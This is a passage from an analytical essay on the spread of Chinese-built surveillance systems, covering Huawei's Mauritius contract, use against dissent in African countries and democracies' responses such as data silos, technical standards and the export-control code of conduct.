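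Huawei made an unsolicited bid to the Mauritian government in early 2015. The government accepted, waived competitive bidding so that Mauritius Telecom could run the system, and borrowed from the Export-Import Bank of China to pay for it. The project cost $455 million in a country of about 1.3 million people. It launched in December 2019 with plans for 4,000 cameras that could recognise faces and number plates, and 2,760 were fully working three years later. When opposition members of parliament asked about the money and the legal basis, the government cited confidentiality clauses in its agreements with Huawei and Mauritius Telecom.

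Many consider Mauritius's data protection law one of the best in Africa, but the prime minister can override it on grounds of national security. V-Dem had listed Mauritius among the ten countries moving fastest towards autocracy, and the police had arrested people for posts critical of the government. Kasenally feared that officials would use the cameras against opponents.

She documents no case in which they did. The political decline had also begun before the cameras arrived, so they can't have started it. Her evidence is about how the government bought the system, through a secret contract with no competition and little debate. Buying it that way harms a democracy even if no one ever misuses the footage.

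A second episode in her essay complicates the idea that norms come from the supplier. In April 2021 the Mauritian communications regulator proposed to route social media traffic through a government server, which would decrypt and store it. The regulator cited four democracies, Germany, Britain, France and India, as precedents, although none of them had anything so intrusive. The proposal met much more resistance than the cameras did. More than 1,500 people and groups sent in comments, and public protest led the government to shelve the plan.

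In her introduction to the collection, Beth Kerley of the Forum asks whether China's model of digital authoritarianism will "come along for the ride" when governments buy from companies such as Huawei. Kalathil and her co-authors had used almost the same words in 2020 to describe what might happen, and the Forum still treated it as an open question nearly three years later.

#### Newer evidence from Africa

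A March 2026 report by the African Digital Rights Network and the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, found more direct signs of abuse. Wairagala Wakabi, one of its editors, summarised it in an April interview with CIVICUS, *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*. Eleven African governments had spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built systems, and Nigeria had spent the most, over $470 million. Wakabi said that the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe used face recognition to identify protesters and opposition leaders, sometimes after a protest had ended. In Mozambique, the government had reportedly put cameras in areas where the opposition had strong support.

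These cases show that governments use the systems for repression, which the 2020 article could only present as a risk, but not that the governments would have been less repressive without the systems. The report's aim was to map Chinese surveillance, so it can't be used to compare Chinese suppliers with others. Wakabi runs a group that campaigns on digital rights, and his statement that governments "consistently" use the systems against dissent goes further than his evidence, which comes from a handful of countries.

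### Do buyers, other sellers or faulty systems change the picture?

Many researchers doubt that a Chinese plan to export authoritarian rule explains these sales. Buyers have problems they want to solve. Greitens found that countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt Chinese platforms. Huawei adjusts its marketing to each region, stressing crime in Latin America, extremism in the Middle East and environmental management in Europe. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) likewise points to price, availability, gaps in infrastructure and local security threats.

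Feldstein's 2019 figures also suggest that Beijing's influence has limits. He found AI surveillance in 36 of the 86 countries that had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, or 42 per cent, which is almost the same as the share of all countries in the index. All 36 appear to have had some Chinese technology, so membership may have affected their choice of supplier more than their decision to buy.

But it is hard to separate demand from supply when the seller's government helps fund the purchase. According to Carter and Carter, Huawei's equipment can be up to 30 per cent cheaper than its competitors', partly because of Chinese subsidies. In the Philippines, officials wanted less crime and faster emergency responses. They agreed to a 12,000-camera network during Xi Jinping's visit in 2018, with a Chinese state bank due to lend about 94 per cent of the cost. Greitens found that countries with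 high crime were more likely to adopt Chinese platforms, and so were countries of strategic importance to China. Beraja and colleagues, however, found no link between Chinese aid and purchases of surveillance AI, though they had no data to test for hidden subsidies.

Kalathil and her co-authors had already acknowledged in 2020 that buyers have their own reasons for wanting the technology, though they emphasised economic growth and internet access more than crime. Their argument also doesn't depend on a plan to spread authoritarianism, since a government that went looking for cameras could still pick up its supplier's practices.

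They had also granted that democracies sell and use such technology. The trade is larger than their few examples suggest. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) covered digital surveillance contracts in Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia with companies from the United States, Britain, China, the European Union and Israel. Large buyers often use several suppliers. In Saudi Arabia, Feldstein found Huawei building safe cities, Britain's BAE providing mass surveillance systems and Japan's NEC supplying face-recognition cameras. Such a customer could still buy from plenty of other sellers if China boycotted it. The comparison is only a limited defence of China, though, because its sales of surveillance AI lean towards less democratic countries, while American sales don't.

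Many of these systems may barely work, a possibility the 2020 concessions did not cover. Lahore, in Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but total crime in the surrounding province stayed flat or rose over the next several years. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines called the government's Chinese surveillance technology "security theater". In Mauritius, members of parliament who asked the police for footage of crimes in their constituencies were told that the cameras were not working or that officers could not access the images. Wakabi said that none of the 11 African countries in the 2026 report had produced compelling evidence that its system achieved its stated purpose.

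A network that fails to reduce crime may still be useful for repression. Police need to watch a whole city to deter thieves, but they may need to follow only a few dozen people to weaken an opposition party. Huawei's staff have helped police do this in Uganda and Zambia. Cameras can also frighten people who don't know how well they work. Wakabi said that activists and journalists were staying away from protests because they feared that the police would identify and later arrest them, though he didn't say how many.

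## What does she want democracies to do, and what has come of it?

Kalathil made most of her proposals on surveillance technology with others, and they became firmer over time. In 2020 she and two colleagues asked democracies to set better rules for technology and to monitor their imports more closely. In 2024, after about a year in the White House, she signed a paper that also called for tighter limits on what American companies may sell.

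### Norms, expertise and local watchdogs

Walker and colleagues gave democracies four goals in 2020. The first is to reinforce democratic principles. Many universities, publishers and media companies already promise transparency and free expression in their charters, and Walker and colleagues want those institutions' leaders to keep these promises when Beijing or Moscow applies pressure. The second is to act together, because authoritarian governments prefer to deal with countries and institutions one at a time. As an example of joint action, they cite a 2018 statement in which the Association of University Presses reaffirmed its principles while governments were pressing publishers to censor.

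The third goal is for each country to have its own experts who can work out how a Chinese company relates to the party-state, since officials who deal with the company need to understand this. The three point to Australia, where journalists, think tanks and academics had started a serious public debate about Chinese influence.

The fourth goal is to meet "the technology challenge" by responding to systems built in authoritarian states and making platforms based in democracies respect democratic norms. They argue that technology doesn't spread freedom automatically, so governments have to write policies aimed at spreading it. They want democracies to "set the standard for accountability, transparency, and human-rights protection". They do not propose export controls, a ban on Chinese equipment or a subsidised alternative to it.

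Their most practical suggestion is that local civil society groups monitor imported systems. Such groups had contributed to the international reporting on ECU 911, and the three thought groups in other countries could learn from this.

But publicity changes little unless a court or a legislature acts on it. The *New York Times* investigation appeared seven years after the first ECU 911 centre opened, and the network has kept growing since. In Mauritius, even members of parliament could not get the details of the Huawei contract. Walker and colleagues think surveillance technology is most dangerous where civil society is weak, which is also where local monitoring is least likely to work.

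Kalathil's solo article for *PRISM* later that year also ends with recommendations, but they concern online influence operations. She thought fact-checking and digital literacy lessons could not solve the problem alone, and she warned that making platforms liable for everything users post might chill free speech. She wanted media companies, universities and technology firms to see themselves as part of the "critical infrastructure" of public information and to act together.

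She also discussed proposals by the researchers Karen Kornbluh and Ellen Goodman for clearer labels on content, limits on forwarding messages and stronger privacy laws. Only the privacy laws have much bearing on surveillance, because a company can't give the police records it never collected.

### Keeping data apart

The Forum published more specific proposals on AI in August 2020, while Kalathil was its senior director. Nicholas Wright's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms* (2020) lists things for civil society groups to work on. The Forum thanked Kalathil among the staff who contributed, but the views are Wright's own.

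Wright thinks surveillance AI becomes powerful when a government combines two kinds of data. These are "broad data", collected in huge volumes from phones and other devices, and "ground truth" data from reliable records such as tax returns, medical files and police reports. The records serve as labels for the broad data, so software can link a pattern of phone movements to the sort of person who produces it. The Chinese authorities do this in Xinjiang, where leaked documents from the detention camps describe a policy of "one person, one file".

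He therefore wants democracies to keep data in separate "silos". The tax office would have no general access to medical records, and agencies would share information case by case, with permission. This contradicts the usual advice from the World Bank and business consultants, who tell organisations to merge their data.

Wright accepts that silos make government slower and messier, but he compares them to the separation of powers, which has the same drawback. Silos also limit the damage from theft. Chinese hackers stole intimate details about some 22 million US government employees from one agency, and they would have got much less if the records had been stored separately.

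He does not oppose surveillance as such. Nineteenth-century Britain needed inspectors and statistics to protect factory workers and control disease, and it became more democratic at the same time. During COVID-19, he thought health officials should record infected people's movements but store the data apart from other records and delete it once they no longer needed it.

The intelligence agency's access to ECU 911 is the kind of thing Wright worried about, and it shows how easily a silo can fail.

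Wright also claims too much when he writes that only silos can deny a surveillance state the data it needs to train its AI. Police can buy face-recognition software that a company has already trained elsewhere. Silos would still restrict what the police could do with it, because the software needs access to named photographs to identify anyone.

Wright also proposes "democratic digital sovereignty". China and Russia use "digital sovereignty" to justify state control of the internet, and he wants democracies to redefine it. A government might let foreign companies analyse its citizens' more personal data only in countries that meet certain standards. Citizens would also have rights against their own government, including laws against routine mass surveillance. The first rule might have prevented a deal like Zimbabwe's with CloudWalk, but only if the government had wanted to prevent it.

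#### An alternative that buyers can afford

Wright also argues that if the leading democracies offer buyers no alternative to Chinese smart cities, the authoritarian model will win by default. He suggests that technical experts and civil society groups work together to develop cheap, preferably open-source tools that local partners could adapt.

That would help with the software, but the cameras, cables and command centre also cost money, and Wright doesn't say who would pay for them. A mayor who wants cameras before the next election is unlikely to turn down Huawei's low prices and a Chinese state loan for better privacy settings.

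#### Technical standards

Wright gives more evidence on standards than Kalathil had in 2017, when her main example was a scheme that the ITU did not adopt. In June 2019 the ITU accepted a standard that the Chinese companies ZTE and China Mobile had proposed for smart street lights. The standard includes an option to add video monitoring and reportedly matches the design of ZTE's own product, which gives the company a head start.

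ITU standards are voluntary, but many governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt them because they lack the resources to write their own. Some have also signed agreements with China that include clauses on standards, and China has translated more than 500 of its domestic standards into English.

An optional feature doesn't make any city film its streets, but it does make filming cheaper to add later.

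Wright warned against exaggerating China's influence. In 2018 China held less than 10 per cent of the secretariats that run technical committees and working groups at the International Organization for Standardization. He also feared that pushing China too hard might split the international standards system, since Beijing was rumoured to be considering a separate Asian organisation.

Wright preferred to get more independent experts into ITU meetings. The ITU revealed little about how it reached decisions, and civil society representatives rarely attended. Experts who attended could promote standards with privacy built in and explain the proposals to countries with few specialists. He expected some Western companies to resist, because their profits depend on collecting personal data.

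### The Summit for Democracy and the export code

Kalathil joined the National Security Council in January 2021 and left in February 2022. According to the USC Annenberg Center on Communication Leadership and Policy, she set up a new directorate there and was the council's top official on democracy and human rights. In Axios' *Biden's whole-of-National Security Council strategy* (2021), a spokesperson named her team among the many that would work on China.

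She organised the first Summit for Democracy, held online in December 2021. Biden used it to announce the Presidential Initiative for Democratic Renewal, an expansion of American support for democracy abroad. According to the White House's *Summit for Democracy Summary of Proceedings* (2021), he and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also chaired closed sessions in which national leaders discussed how to strengthen democracy.

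On 10 December the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative at the summit, with support from Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. This was the summit's most direct response to the trade in surveillance technology. Kalathil's biography at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, credits her with the summit and the anti-corruption strategy, but not with the export initiative. She may have helped to shape the initiative, but it is safer to treat it as government policy than as her own proposal.

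Export controls require companies to get a licence before selling certain products abroad. Surveillance tools are often "dual-use": the same product can help police catch a kidnapper or track a journalist, so the licensing decision depends heavily on the buyer. The White House's *Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative Launched at the Summit for Democracy* (2021) describes a plan to write a voluntary code for considering human rights in those decisions. The participating governments also meant to share information about threats, compare their laws and help other countries improve their controls.

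The United States was already using a stronger tool, the Commerce Department's Entity List, which cuts listed foreign organisations off from American technology. In July 2021 the department added Chinese organisations that had enabled abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In November it added four companies that dealt in hacking tools: NSO Group and Candiru of Israel, Positive Technologies of Russia, and a Singaporean consultancy.

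The participating governments published the code on 30 March 2023, at the second summit, more than a year after Kalathil left. Thompson Hine, a law firm, lists 24 subscribing states, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. *Export Controls Linked with Human Rights Concerns in New Initiative*, by another firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, adds Costa Rica. Israel is on neither list, although two of the four hacking companies that the United States penalised in November 2021 are Israeli.

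The code is two pages long and contains six non-binding political commitments. The main one is to control exports of dual-use technology to buyers who could use it for serious human rights abuses. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023) notes that the United States also changed its own regulations so that protecting human rights became an explicit reason for adding an organisation to the Entity List. That change has legal force for American exporters. Gibson Dunn treats it as part of the same effort, but another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), thought it unclear whether the code itself would alter American licensing.

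Since September 2021, a binding European Union rule has required companies to get a licence to export even unlisted "cyber-surveillance" products if the authorities warn that the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The law defines these products as ones specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunications systems. That definition clearly covers spyware but may not cover an ordinary network of visible street cameras.

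#### What export controls can reach

Export controls do little about the sales that worried Kalathil most. They apply only to goods leaving the countries that impose them, and China has not subscribed to the code, so Huawei can still sell its "safe city" surveillance systems to anyone. Democracies can only deny Chinese manufacturers some components and software, or restrict their own companies' sales.

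Democracies could still find it worthwhile to restrict their own sales, since Beraja and colleagues linked falling election quality to imports of surveillance AI from the United States as well as from China. But a single refusal to sell achieves little if the buyer can go elsewhere, as Saudi Arabia could. Britain and Japan, two of its suppliers, have since subscribed to the code, but each still makes its own licensing decisions.

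Ecuador also subscribed to the code, though it mainly buys these systems. The code covers exports, so it doesn't affect how Ecuador's government uses the thousands of cameras connected to ECU 911. It also doesn't help a country that wants to replace a Chinese system, and the aims announced in 2021 did not include paying for an alternative.

### Since she left government

Kalathil's clearest known statement on surveillance technology since 2022 is again a joint one, the short CNAS paper *Leading the Free World*, which she wrote with Tod Lindberg and eight others in October 2024. The group, which CNAS (2024) described as a bipartisan task force, addressed its advice to the next administration.

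The paper ranges from election interference to military aid, and one paragraph deals with surveillance. The ten write that dictators stay in power partly by using technology to control their citizens, and that this technology is "often of U.S. design and source". They want Washington to expand its export and sanctions rules on hacking tools, face recognition and other surveillance technology. They also want future administrations to examine exports of advanced chips that can train AI systems for repression. Elsewhere in the paper, they call for democracies to form new groups to work on technology and to counter authoritarian influence in the ITU.

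This goes well beyond the 2020 article, which criticised Western researchers and companies for their part in Xinjiang but proposed no controls on what they could supply. The advice on chips would be hard to carry out. The same chip can train a translation program or a system for tracking protesters, and a licensing officer can judge only by the buyer's identity and promises. The ten don't explain how to tell the two uses apart.

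The next administration relaxed at least one important chip restriction. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The decision was mainly about trade and national security and had little to do with the use of AI for repression.

#### Surveillance at home

Democracies also weaken their case when they misuse the same tools. *Surveillance Technology & the Global Decline in Democracy*, which summarizes a Federation of American Scientists research project, mentions wrongful arrests of black and brown people across the United States alongside the tracking of Uyghurs and the suppression of activists in Uganda. A foreign official who wants to justify a new system can point to the American cases without mentioning that these abuses differ greatly in scale, or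 that people in the United States can challenge a wrongful arrest in court. When the Mauritian regulator proposed to decrypt social media traffic, it cited laws in four democracies.

Ishan Sharma's *A Strategy to Blend Domestic and Foreign Policy* (2021) proposed that the new Biden administration pursue surveillance reform at home and abroad together. Lindberg, Kalathil and their co-authors take a similar position. They reject the idea that America must fix its own democracy before supporting others, and they call privacy a basic right that the United States should protect better. They don't say what rules this would mean for American police, such as requiring a warrant before a face-recognition search. Such rules would make the American position more credible, and Washington could adopt them without China's agreement.

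#### Money for democracy programmes

The ten authors also wanted more money for democracy work abroad. The Biden administration had requested over $3 billion for 2025, $88 million more than Congress had provided for 2023, but the authors thought the money was spread too thinly and that demand was growing much faster than funding.

American support then fell sharply. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, where Kalathil had once worked, and withheld money Congress had approved for the NED, which runs the Forum. The NED sued in March, and in August a federal judge issued a preliminary ruling in its favour.

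The cuts matter for her proposals because the 2020 article relied heavily on local groups to find out what imported systems do. Many such groups depend on foreign grants, especially in countries where criticising the government scares off local donors. Export rules can't replace these groups, because a licensing officer in Washington may learn who is buying a system, but usually only someone in the country can discover that the intelligence agency is watching the emergency cameras.
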